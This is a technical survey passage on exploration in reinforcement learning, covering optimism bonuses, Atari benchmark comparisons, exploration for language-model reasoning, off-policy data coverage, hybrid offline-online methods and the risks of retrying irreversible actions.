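In a problem with several states, the agent also has to get back to the state where it can take the neglected action. Suppose a room lies behind two doors. At each door, the agent can leave, which gives 0 and ends the episode, or open the door, which gives −1. In the room, going left gives −10 and going right gives +10. The best plan earns a total of −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. In its first episode, the agent opens both doors and goes left.

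Let the agent use Q-learning with α = 1 and γ = 1, starting from estimates of 0. When it chooses, it adds a bonus of 3/(N + 1) to each estimate, where N is the number of times it has tried that action in that state. One version of the agent uses the bonus only for choosing. Another also includes it in the targets, so that the target for opening a door contains the highest score behind the door instead of the highest estimate. These are the scores after the first trip:

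| Action | Bonus in choices only | Bonus in choices and targets |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at door 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Open door 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Leave at door 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Open door 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Go left | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| Go right | 3 | 3 |

When the bonus affects only the agent's choices, the agent leaves at the first door several times, then opens it once more and leaves at the second. Opening the first door now has a score of −1 + 1 = 0, while leaving always has a positive score, so the agent never opens it again. Going right still has its full bonus, but this doesn't affect the scores at the first door. When the bonus is in the targets, the agent opens both doors on its second trip and goes right. With a bigger bonus of 10/(N + 1), even the agent that uses the bonus only to choose actions goes right on its fourth trip through the first door.

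In this example, the bonus also guides the agent inside the room. If the bonus applied only to the doors, the agent might return and make the same mistake. If the agent went right only 10% of the time, it would probably get another −10 on a single return trip, and it would need 22 trips for a 90% chance of at least one success.

Guarantees exist for problems with several steps, but they demand a lot of exploration. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, describe a method from 2018 called UCB-H. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, it starts every estimate at H, the highest possible total, and adds this bonus to each target:

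2√(H³ ln(SAT/p) / N)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the total number of steps, and p is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With three-step episodes, three states, two actions, T = 30,000 and p = 0.05, the bonus drops below 1 only after the agent has tried the same action at the same step about 1,600 times. A bonus of 1 is a third of the most an entire episode can earn. According to Steier, the number of episodes the best possible methods need for a given accuracy grows like SAH³, so doubling the episode length H multiplies that number by eight.

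### Keeping a neural network optimistic

Networks usually start with outputs near 0. Where rewards are never negative, that is the lowest value an action could have, so the agent's initial estimates are pessimistic. Rashid and colleagues give an example with two actions that have rewards of 0.1 and 1. Whichever action a greedy agent tries first, that action's estimated value rises above 0, and the agent takes it forever.

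Raising the network's initial outputs doesn't solve this, because training on some actions changes the estimates for the others. Rashid and colleagues set ten small networks to output 3 everywhere and trained them on a few data points. Away from those points, the outputs did not reliably stay high, and they varied widely between networks.

Adding a bonus to the reward, usually β/√N, directly raises the estimate only for actions the agent has taken. An untried action's estimate rises only if the network happens to generalize the increase to it.

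Their method, OPIQ, therefore keeps the optimism outside the network. The agent chooses by

Q(s, a) + C/(N(s, a) + 1)^M

and uses the same sum in its targets, as in the example with the doors. C sets the size of the bonus and M how fast it fades. OPIQ also adds the usual β/√N to the reward. Because few images ever repeat exactly, the agent counts visits to simplified versions of them.

Rashid and colleagues tested OPIQ and a range of other methods, with eight seeds each, in a maze whose only reward was at the goal. Only OPIQ and reduced versions of it found the goal. One reduced version differed from an unsuccessful baseline only in using the bonus to choose actions, so that use of the bonus explains why it succeeded. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, OPIQ reliably reached 12 rooms, clearly more than the other methods, within 50 million frames, a quarter of the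 usual training time.

These tasks test whether an agent finds distant rewards, and an action that has already brought a penalty is a harder case for OPIQ. Its bonus depends on the number of tries but not on time, so it doesn't grow while the agent neglects the action. In the running example with M = 1, an agent that averages its rewards would abandon B for good once B's reward sum reached about −C, as if B had started with a reward sum of about C. The bonus fades even faster with larger values of M. In practice OPIQ also makes occasional random moves, and the agent would have to rely on these to try B again.

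### Bonuses on Atari games

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes optimistic starting values from count-based and prediction-error bonuses. A prediction-error bonus rewards the agent for observations that a learned model predicts badly, on the assumption that these are new.

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested both types under equal conditions. They added each bonus to Rainbow, a successor of DQN, and trained the agent for 200 million frames per game. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, where ε-greedy exploration did poorly. Agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points in that game, and the agent with one of the oldest bonuses, based on counts, reached 5,000.

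Exploration bonuses did no better than ε-greedy on five of six games known for difficult exploration. On easier games, the count-based bonus did worse than ε-greedy in every game but one, and the prediction-error bonuses matched it. The researchers suggest that a bonus can distort the reward the agent is trying to maximize.

A longer version, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), extended the comparison to all the Atari games. The result held when the researchers tuned the bonuses for easy games, and training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard ones. They conclude that better network designs may explain much of the apparent progress in Montezuma's Revenge. Like the churn experiments, this comparison used game scores, which don't show whether an agent returned to actions it had wrongly abandoned.

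### When novelty points elsewhere

A bonus can also lead an agent in the wrong direction even when the agent maximizes it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies policies that maximize such bonuses perfectly, with no other reward, so insufficient learning cannot explain their behavior.

Their main example is a machine whose alarm may go off once, after an unknown delay, or stay silent forever. When the machine starts, the agent must commit to one of two modes. If it chooses inspection, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever go off, but the display stays dark from then on. If it chooses play, the display keeps showing random digits and colors whose probabilities the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. Inspection is more informative because an agent that inspects could still simulate the display.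 An agent that plays can never rule out a later alarm, no matter how long the machine has been silent.

With the count-based bonus they analyze, every optimal policy skips inspection if the bonus accumulates over at least 64 steps, because the display keeps producing varied observations. Bonuses for surprising observations also lead the agent to skip inspection at every discount factor below 1. In the running example, a third action that produced harmless random noise could draw the agent away from B in the same way.

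Rewarding the agent for information about the environment avoids this mistake. When the agent's reward is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which world it is in, it chooses inspection at every discount factor below 1. Viteri and colleagues prove that, with finitely many possible worlds that all have a positive prior probability, a strictly more informative policy always earns a higher total of this reward. But two other rewards for changes in belief give more for learning three facts one at a time than for learning the same three and a fourth all at once, because several small changes add up to more reward than one large one.

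The theorem doesn't make the calculation practical for large agents, and an agent still has to weigh information against ordinary reward. But it does indicate that a bonus for B should measure how much another try would reveal about B's payout odds.

### Bonuses for language models

Counting visits is difficult for a language model because it hardly ever writes the same long answer twice. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count final answers instead. Even with many samples, their models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average. An answer that a model has given N times to a problem earns a bonus proportional to 1/√N, capped at its value for N = 1.

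Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on mathematics problems, with three seeds per method and GRPO as the baseline. An exploration bonus helped the models solve more training problems but didn't consistently improve their test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus made the models repeat known mistakes. A checker always gives the same final answer the same reward, so a reward of 0 isn't bad luck, and trying that answer again will also earn 0.

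Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus for its first three appearances, nothing on the fourth and a negative bonus after that. This version improved test scores for both models.

Reasoning that leads to a wrong answer may have had a good opening and failed only because of a later mistake. Song and colleagues apply the bonus to the reasoning and not to the final answer, so it can encourage a neglected opening that leads to a new answer. But the model has to write that opening before it can receive the bonus, which can be a problem if training has made its output less varied. In their experiments, plain GRPO over long training solved fewer of the training problems than the untrained model did with the same number of samples. An unsolved problem gives GRPO no signal, so the researchers conclude that the loss of variety spread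 from problems the model had already solved.

Another of their methods penalizes repeated answers within a batch. On unsolved problems, its groups of eight samples contained 5.4 different answers on average, compared with 4.8 under GRPO and 4.9 with the constant subtracted. The batch method solved fewer training problems than the count-based method but kept more variety at test time.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) replaces counts with a measure, based on the model's internal activations, that favors answers unlike earlier ones. *Count Counts* (2025) calculates the bonus from the cumulative uncertainty, because adding up a bonus for each step can overstate it. If each of 1,000 steps adds an independent uncertainty of 1, the total uncertainty is √1,000, or about 32, but bonuses of 1 per step add up to 1,000.

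*CDE* (2025) caps the bonus for an unlikely answer at |r|/κ, where r is the answer's ordinary reward and κ is a constant. The cap keeps the model from producing nonsense to get the bonus, but it also limits how much the bonus can help penalized answers. If κ is above 1, an answer with a reward of −1 still has a negative total, and if wrong answers earn 0, their bonus is also 0.

### Exploration through retrying

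Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, do without a bonus. They reason that exploring pays only because an agent can try again, so their objective, ReMax, scores a policy by the best of M tries:

J(π) = E[max(μ(A₁), …, μ(A_M))]

The actions A₁ to A_M are independent draws from the policy, μ(a) is the value of action a, and the average also runs over the agent's uncertainty about those values. In one of their examples, there is a 75% chance that action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives 0, and otherwise the rewards are reversed. With M = 1, the best policy always takes action 1. With M = 2, it takes action 1 75% of the time, and with M = 3, 63%, because drawing the same action again adds nothing.

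In the running example, suppose again that the agent knows A is worth 0 and initially considers every success rate for B equally likely. If it maximizes the best of two draws, it takes B one time in six after one penalty. After ten penalties and no success, it takes B about once in 20,000 steps. With this objective, as with Thompson sampling, how often the agent tries B therefore depends on the amount of evidence. On bandits with ten actions and 1,000 steps, Nishimori and colleagues found that ReMax lost about as little reward as UCB1 and Thompson sampling.

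Their deep version, RePPO, has no explicit measure of uncertainty. It uses the critic's current estimates and treats their changes during training as a substitute. It also allows fractional values of M, written m. If the critic values A at 0 and B at −1, and the policy takes B with probability p, the objective is −p^m, which changes with p at a rate of

−m p^(m−1)

When p is 1%, this is −1 for m = 1, −0.48 for m = 1.2 and −0.02 for m = 2. RePPO therefore slows the decline of a penalized action but doesn't reverse it while the critic's estimate stays low.

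On four simplified Atari games with ten seeds each, RePPO scored best with m between 1.2 and 1.4, where it beat PPO with an entropy bonus. On Craftax, a large survival game, Nishimori and colleagues trained five seeds per method for a billion steps. These are the average scores as a percentage of the maximum reward:

| Method | No entropy bonus | With entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.31 | 11.66 |
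| PPO with a critic for action values | 9.31 | 11.85 |
| PPO with a prediction-error bonus | 9.62 | 11.68 |
| RePPO, m = 1.2 | 11.87 | not tested |
| RePPO, m = 1.4 | 10.79 | not tested |

RePPO matches a tuned entropy bonus here but doesn't clearly beat it. The researchers think its agents mostly acted more randomly rather than planning how to return to poorly known states. A follow-up, *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), extends the method to continuous actions such as motor forces and again describes the effect as random exploration.

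### Conditions for optimism to suffice

Optimism can be expected to correct an undeserved penalty if all of the following hold:

- The bonus is on the scale of the rewards, so that it can outweigh the worst early result.
- The bonus outlasts the penalty, either by growing while the agent neglects the action or because some other form of exploration continues.
- The bonus reaches the earlier states from which the agent has to set out.
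- The agent makes enough retries to average out bad luck and to improve what it does after the action.
- The bonus renews itself if the environment can change.

UCB1 meets the last condition only weakly. Suppose B gives −0.2 on average for the first million steps, and the agent doubles its bonus because rewards range from −1 to 1. By then it will have taken B about 2,500 times and will be taking it roughly once every 3,000 steps. If B improves to +0.2, its average needs about 2,500 more tries to reach 0, although the agent takes B more often as B's score rises. The longer B was bad, the more slowly the agent adapts to the change.

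The agent can renew the bonus by discarding old data. If it uses only the last 10,000 steps for its averages, counts and logarithm, old penalties drop out of the averages and B's count falls when the agent takes it less often. But as long as B stays bad, which may be indefinitely, the agent takes it on about 9% of steps and loses an average of almost 0.02 points per step.

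## When is off-policy data enough?

If a penalized action really is bad, the agent loses reward each time it retries it. Data that another policy has already collected can replace some of these retries. The data are enough to correct an undeserved penalty if they include the action in the states where the agent would take it, followed by behavior good enough to show the action's value.

The room behind two doors shows why the last condition matters. Suppose everyone in a dataset opens both doors and then goes left. The dataset has plenty of examples of opening the first door, but an agent that learns from observed returns will value this action at −12, even though its value is 8 if the agent goes right. If Q-learning starts with an estimate of 0 for going right, which is untried, it will value opening the first door at −1, which is still below the 0 for leaving.

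### Coverage and the concentrability coefficient

Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the states and actions whose values the agent must estimate. A common measure is the single-policy concentrability coefficient, on which *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) bases its analysis:

C* = the largest value of d*(s, a) / d_b(s, a)

Here d*(s, a) is how often the best policy visits state s and takes action a there, and d_b(s, a) is how often the policy that collected the data does so. If the best policy collected the data, C* is 1. If the best policy takes an action in a state where the data policy never takes it, C* is infinite. Actions that the best policy never takes don't affect C*, however rare they are in the data.

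*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins with the bandit, because a single state is enough to show the problem. The best policy in the running example always takes B, so C* is 1 divided by B's share of the data. B's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.98. If the data policy did not react to those rewards, the typical error of B's average after N steps is therefore 0.98√(C*/N). For 10,000 steps, this gives:

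| B's share of the data | C* | Tries of B | Typical error | Chance that B's average is below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5,000 | 0.014 | negligible |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 0.03 | below one in a billion |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.31 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.98 | 40% |

Each time B's share falls by a factor of 100, the error grows tenfold. At a share of 0.01%, a dataset would contain one try of B on average, and 37% of such datasets would contain none.

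With several states, the probabilities of choosing the best actions multiply. If the data policy opens each of the two doors 10% of the time and then goes right 10% of the time, only one episode in 1,000 follows the best plan, so C* is 1,000. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) proves an upper bound on the agent's loss that scales as √(H³SC*/n), where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and n the number of episodes. For the same guarantee, an agent with a C* of 1,000 needs 1,000 times as many episodes as one that learns from the best policy's data.

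An agent can sometimes learn to do better than the data policy even when C* is infinite. Suppose a dataset contains A and C equally often and never B. C* is infinite, but an agent can learn from these data to take A every time and earn 0 per step, while the data policy earned −0.1. It can't learn that B is better still. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the data policy when C* is infinite, which is too strong. Steier distinguishes the coverage an agent inherits from the coverage it creates by exploring, and an offline agent has only the first kind.

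Even full coverage may not be enough when estimates share weights. In *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning* (2022), Manek and Kolter construct a three-state problem with true values of 1, 2.2 and 1.05, which two weights can represent almost exactly. Their learner, like Q-learning, computes its targets from its own estimates. As the three states' shares of the data approach about 50.3%, 5.7% and 44%, the error in the learned values grows without limit, even though every state is well represented. Penalizing large weights, a standard precaution, doesn't reliably prevent this.

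### Where the missing evidence can come from

An agent has several possible sources of data about B besides trying it again. Whether they help depends on why the estimate is low:

| Source | Unlucky penalty | Outdated penalty | Early clumsiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own replay buffer | Not if it holds only the penalty | Not without tries since the change | Yes, once the agent has learned the later moves |
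| Demonstrations | Yes, if they include enough tries | Only if they are recent enough | Yes, if the demonstrator continues well |
| Other agents' experience | Yes, unless those agents also stopped after bad luck | Only tries since the change | Only if some of them continued well |
| A simulator | Yes, if its payout odds are right | Only if someone has updated it | Yes, because the agent can practice |

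Replaying an unlucky penalty can make the estimate worse. With a step size of 0.1, a first reward of −1 lowers B's estimate from 0 to −0.1. Replaying that one experience 21 times lowers it to −0.90, although the agent has no new evidence about B. Once the buffer is full, new experience pushes out the penalty, which stops the replays from lowering a tabular estimate further but doesn't raise it.

A learned model of the environment has the same weakness. If the agent fits the model to a buffer in which B has only given −1, the model will predict −1 for B no matter how many more tries the agent simulates. A simulator can provide new evidence if engineers built it from independent knowledge of B's odds.

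Demonstrations show what an action is worth to the demonstrator. If an expert opens both doors and goes right, the recordings correctly show that this plan is worth 8. But opening the doors is worth −10 to an agent that still goes left 90% of the time, so the demonstrations help that agent only if it also learns to go right. An expert who shares the agent's mistaken belief about B will not demonstrate B.

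Whether pooling the experience of many agents is safer depends on which agents are in the pool. In the running example, the greedy agents that abandoned B each stopped when the sum of B's rewards first reached −1, after an average of five tries. Pooling the data from a million such agents gives B an average reward of −1/5 = −0.2, when its true value is 0.2. The pooled rewards look exactly like those of action C, and adding more agents of this kind doesn't change the result. To correct the average, the pool also has to include the third of agents that never gave up on B. They keep taking it, so their data soon outweigh the rest and bring the average close to 0.2.

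### Importance weighting

Importance weighting corrects for differences between how often the data policy takes an action and how often the policy of interest does. It multiplies each reward by the ratio of the two probabilities:

estimate = (1/N) × the sum of r × π(a)/π_b(a)

N is the number of steps in the dataset, π(a) is the probability of action a under the policy of interest, and π_b(a) is the probability the data policy gave to a when it chose a. To estimate the value of always taking B, we weight each step with A by 0 and each step with B by 1/π_b(B).

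This weighting removes the sampling bias because the probabilities cancel. If the data policy takes B 1% of the time, B's rewards appear on 1% of steps and count 100 times each, so each step's expected contribution is 0.01 × 100 × 0.2 = 0.2, which is B's mean reward. This holds even if earlier rewards changed the probability, as long as the agent recorded the probability it used, so the method avoids the bias that Denrell found in plain averages.

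An estimate that is right on average can still be useless in any one dataset. Suppose the data policy takes B with probability 0.1% and the dataset has 100 steps. About 90% of such datasets don't include B at all, so the estimate is 0. Nearly all the others include B once, and because its reward is multiplied by 1,000, the estimate is +10 or −10, even though B's true value must lie between −1 and 1. To get the typical error down to 0.1, the researcher needs about 1,000 steps if B's probability is 10%, 10,000 if it is 1%, and 100,000 if it is 0.1%.

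*On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) proves that, for bandits, plain averaging of B's rewards is less sensitive to large weights than importance weighting is. If we add 10 to all rewards in the dataset where B makes up 1% of 10,000 steps, the typical error of the plain average stays at 0.10. The typical error of the importance-weighted estimate becomes 1.02, because that estimate also depends on how many times the policy happened to take B (90 or 110, for example). So the plain average is the better choice when there is one state and the data policy did not react to rewards.

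Weighting becomes much harder when the value depends on a sequence of actions, because the weights multiply. If the data policy takes each of ten required actions half the time, an episode that contains all ten gets a weight of 2^10 = 1,024, and only one episode in 1,024 counts. With twenty actions, about one in a million counts. Capping the weights reduces the variance but brings back bias. With a cap of 20, an action with a probability of 1% and a value of 0.2 gets an average estimate of 0.04.

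Weighting can't help if the data policy never takes B. The weight would be 1/0, and the data contains no reward for B to multiply by it. The dataset would be the same even if B were worth 100. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) therefore assumes that all weights are finite. Once a greedy agent stops taking B, the data it collects violates this assumption.

### Combining old data with new experience

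In hybrid learning, an agent has a fixed dataset and can also act. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a simple hybrid algorithm, Hy-Q. In each round, the agent acts greedily, stores the results, and refits its estimates to the offline dataset and its own experience together. The offline data always remain a substantial part of the mixture.

The proof splits the agent's loss into the same two parts as the analysis of Cal-QL, but it compares the agent with any policy e that the dataset covers. The offline data limit how far the agent can underestimate policy e, and the agent's own experience limits how far it can overestimate its own policy. The agent needs no exploration bonus because either its estimates are accurate along its own path and it does about as well as policy e, or it goes somewhere new and learns from what it finds. If another agent's data cover B well, those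 data are enough to bring a greedy agent back to B.

The guarantee assumes that the agent's value functions can represent all the targets exactly and that a certain kind of complexity in the problem is limited. In return, it requires less coverage than a finite C* does. If data on other actions determine the weights behind B's value, the dataset can cover B in this sense without including B itself.

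Song and colleagues tested Hy-Q on a combination lock with 100 steps and ten actions per step, only one of which leads onward. Random play would open it once in 10^100 attempts. In the harder of two datasets, the states came from the best policy but the actions were random, so about 10% of the actions recorded in each state were right. Hy-Q solved the task with 500,000 offline samples and at most 25 million online ones. The best online method needed 5 to 10 times as many samples in total. CQL and behavior cloning, which imitates the actions in the data, both failed on this dataset.

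They also tested Hy-Q on Montezuma's Revenge, using data from an expert that scored about 6,400 points. They replaced none, 20% or 50% of the expert's data with random play. With 100,000 offline samples, Hy-Q learned about ten times faster than an online agent with a prediction-error bonus. It was the only method that did well when half the data were random. DQfD, an earlier method for learning from demonstrations, did well with pure expert data, did worse with 20% random play, and failed with 50%. Its training loss favors the actions in the dataset over all others, which is harmful if many of those actions are poor. Such a loss could also keep the estimated value of a good action too low if the demonstrator never took it.

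Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to neural networks in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. Their method, RLPD, draws half of each training batch from the offline data and half from the agent's own buffer, with no offline training beforehand. It also makes many updates per step, trains a group of critics, and uses layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network so that estimates for untried actions can't grow without limit. Unlike CQL, layer normalization isn't designed to lower those estimates.

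On 21 tasks with ten seeds each, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier results. On one of them, opening a door with a robot hand, it scored 2.5 times as high. For three robot-hand tasks, the researchers also cut the data from 500 recorded attempts to the 22 that were human demonstrations. RLPD still beat the earlier methods, but without layer normalization it made no progress on any of the three.

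In the running example, such mixing can bring the agent back to B. Suppose a greedy agent draws −1 on its first try of B and switches to A, while its offline dataset contains 10,000 tries of B, making up 1% of the data. After 100 steps, B also makes up 1% of the agent's own data, so the single penalty carries as much weight in the batches as all 10,000 offline tries. The estimate that best fits the batches is then −0.4, halfway between 0.2 and −1. As the agent keeps taking A, the penalty becomes a smaller part of its data. After 500 steps, the best-fitting estimate rises above 0 and the agent returns to B, without having tried it in between.

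Ball and colleagues also tried putting all the offline data into the agent's own buffer at the start. With plentiful data of medium quality, this helped at first but limited later improvement, probably because too little of each batch came from the agent's current behavior. The exact proportion mattered less, and batches with 25% offline data worked nearly as well as those with 50% in some tasks.

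### Can the agent discard the old data?

Keeping the old data takes a lot of computing resources when the dataset is large. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) first show how dropping it after offline training can hurt performance. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rate of CQL agents fell to nearly zero and did not recover. Cal-QL agents recovered but hardly improved on their starting level.

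The paper describes a downward spiral of undervaluation. An agent that starts to act soon reaches states where its targets depend on actions outside the old dataset. Pessimistic training has given these actions very low estimates, so the targets are low too. They pull down the estimates for the actions the agent has just taken, and those estimates are then used in later targets. Keeping offline data in each batch reduced the problem, and more so as the share rose from 5% to 10% to 25%.

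Their remedy is WSRL. The agent first acts for 5,000 warm-up steps with its offline policy unchanged. It then trains on these steps and its later experience with an ordinary online method, without pessimism. In seven simulated tasks, WSRL learned faster than other methods that discard the old data, and it often beat methods that keep it. Starting the buffer with 5,000 old transitions instead of fresh ones worked less well. Nakamoto and colleagues had found that dropping pessimism often ruined fine-tuning, so the warm-up data and more stable critics appear to explain why WSRL can do without it.

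In a test where a real robot arm inserted a plastic block with pegs into a frame, the offline policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes of WSRL, including 11 of warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning that builds on RLPD, used the same offline data but started without a trained policy, and succeeded in none after 50 minutes. This is a single task, but it shows that half-and-half mixing doesn't always work.

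The warm-up solves a different problem from the undervaluation of B. Its data come from the offline policy, so they contain nothing about B if that policy avoids it. Once the agent discards the dataset, any evidence in B's favor remains only in the critic's weights, where later updates can overwrite it. If an agent needs 10,000 old tries of B to outweigh one bad outcome, it should keep the data from those tries.

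### Learning from another agent's mistakes

All these hybrid methods let the agent act. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well an agent learns only from another agent's experience. They trained pairs of DoubleDQN agents on 57 Atari games. The active agent played, and both agents learned from its experience, using the same batches in the same order. The two differed only in their random starting weights, yet the passive agent generally did far worse. After 100 million steps, they ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of states on average.

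In a second experiment, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained active one. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data, which came from the same policy it had started with. The copy's performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this to poor estimates for actions that the active agent rarely takes. If the active agent has 18 actions and moves at random 1% of the time, it takes each action it doesn't prefer about once in 1,800 visits to a state. If the passive agent overestimates one of these actions, it will take that action almost every time it plays. Like any offline agent, it can't learn from the results.

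Several variations support this explanation. Passive agents did better when the active agent made more random moves, and worse when they themselves made more updates on the same data. A passive agent that trained only its last layer, and shared the earlier layers with the active agent, did about as well as the active agent. Giving the passive agent the active agent's targets stopped it from overestimating values relative to the active agent, but barely reduced the gap in performance. Self-reinforcing overestimates therefore make the problem worse but don't cause it.

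The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. RLPD's even split is consistent with this, although Ball and colleagues chose it for other reasons.

An agent that undervalues B can get the successes it lacks from another agent's experience. But that experience may include little data on the actions the first agent wrongly prefers to B, because the other agent had no reason to take them. This would not matter if the agent stored its values in a table and had enough data on every action, but an agent that uses a network needs some experience of its own to find out which of its other estimates are too high.

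Later work has mostly refined this picture. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) repeats the experiment with different optimizers and learning algorithms, and suggests that Q-learning doesn't extract enough from another agent's data to learn complex behavior. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) extends the design to agents that learn a model of their environment. It adds a passive agent that can use the active agent's entire final buffer from the start, including its best episodes. The paper describes the active agent as self-correcting because it can test its model through its own actions, which neither kind of passive agent can do.

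Purely passive learning can succeed under other conditions. Ostrovski and colleagues note that earlier researchers trained strong Atari agents offline on all 200 million transitions from a training run, whereas the passive agents in their own study learned from a buffer of one million. Larger buffers slowed those agents' decline but did not prevent it. Pessimistic methods such as CQL can manage with less data, but they undervalue good actions that are rare in it.

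## When is it better not to try a penalized action again?

Whether a retry is worth its cost depends on how often the agent will face the same choice again. In its simplest form, the trade-off is

value of a retry = p × g × N − (1 − p) × c

Here p is the probability that the action is better than the alternative, g is the gain per use if it is better, N is the number of uses left, including the trial, and c is the expected loss during the trial if the action is worse.

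### One belief, two horizons

Suppose an agent knows that action A is worth 0. It has tried another action once and received −1. Before trying it, the agent considered it equally likely to be B, worth 0.2, or C, worth −0.2. B gives −1 in 40% of trials and C in 60%, so after the penalty the probability that the action is B is 40%. The agent's estimate of the action's value is now 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.04.

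Let the trial consist of 100 tries, after which the agent keeps the action only if it brought more successes than penalties. If the action is C, the trial loses 20 points on average. With 1,000 uses left, the retry is worth

0.4 × 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 20 = 68 points

With 120 uses left, it is worth 9.6 − 12 = −2.4 points, so the agent should stay with A. (A hundred tries sometimes point to the wrong answer, which lowers the first figure to about 64.)

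An agent that can stop using C at any time needs fewer remaining uses to make a retry worthwhile. Working backward from the last use shows that a retry is worthwhile with six uses left, by 0.003 points, but not with five. Discounting shortens the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, a constant reward at every step is never worth more than ten undiscounted steps of it, however long the agent runs.

If the action is B, an agent that stops trying it now will permanently underestimate its value by 0.24. With five uses left, stopping is still the right decision given what the agent knows.

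### Greedy choice over a fixed number of steps

Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study this trade-off for bandits in which every reward is 0 or 1 and the number of steps T is fixed. Their agent tries each action once, then always takes the action with the highest score:

score = (successes + α) / (tries + β)

Plain greedy choice uses α = β = 0. Setting both to k credits every action with k imaginary successes, just as the optimistic starting values described earlier do.

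The main theorem splits the agent's regret into the loss from settling on a worse action and the cost of giving up more slowly on the others. With two actions and β = 0, the upper bound is approximately

(Tδ/2) e^(−2αδ/σ²) + α

where δ is the gap between the two success rates and σ² is the variance of the better action's rewards. A larger α shrinks the first term exponentially and raises the second in proportion.

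With success rates of 60% and 50%, the bound over 1,000 steps is 50 with no credit and falls to about 5.7 at the best α, about 4.5. Over 24 steps or fewer, any credit raises the bound, so plain greedy choice minimizes it. That doesn't prove plain greedy choice is best in such short problems, because the theorem assumes a large α and is of little use for α near zero.

The simulations begin at 1,200 steps, well beyond that range. They cover 24 settings with two or five actions, each with 100 random bandits and 5,000 runs per bandit. These are the average regrets in two of the settings:

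| Method | 2 actions, 1,200 steps | 5 actions, 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, credit set using T | 4.11 | 17.2 |
| Greedy, credit set without knowing T | 4.16 | 18.0 |
| Information-directed sampling | 4.75 | 19.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.04 | 24.1 |
| UCB1 | 21.4 | 114 |
| Plain greedy | 42.5 | 132 |

The version that is given T had the lowest regret of any usable method in all 24 settings, on average 13.5% below the best established competitor. The "greedy advantage" therefore depends on starting with a carefully chosen credit. Plain greedy agents had about ten times as much regret in the two-action setting. Zhou and colleagues also note that for any fixed credit, regret eventually grows in proportion to time. Their agent can perform well despite occasionally abandoning a good action because it keeps this rare enough for the steps that remain.

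### When the agent can't undo a try

In these bandits, a bad try loses at most 1 point. If a try can destroy or trap the agent, the possible loss includes all the reward it would have earned afterward, so having more steps left no longer makes a retry more worthwhile. Suppose the agent now earns 1 point per step, and a single retry would settle whether the action is better but has probability q of ending all future reward. If the action has probability p of being better by g points per step, then over the N remaining steps the expected benefit of the retry is p × g × N and the expected loss is q × N. N cancels when the two are compared, so with p = 0.4 and g = 0.2, the retry is a mistake whenever q exceeds 8%, no matter how many steps remain.

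The convergence theorems for Q-learning don't apply when an agent can't get back to a state, because they require it to keep trying every action there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) says that much of the field avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other. In such an environment, the agent can recover from any mistake.

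Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption and consider strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the value of such an agent's policy approaches the best value still attainable from its current position. Their theorem also assumes that rewards close to the maximum can't last forever, a condition called No Heaven. Under these conditions, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or ends up unable to do anything that carries a lasting risk of destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer harm itself.

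The argument is that the agent must keep trying everything, roughly because it can never rule out an environment in which an action that has always failed will succeed next time. If it keeps getting chances to take actions that each carry at least a fixed risk of destroying it, it will take them often enough to be destroyed. With a 1% risk each time, an agent has about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 tries.

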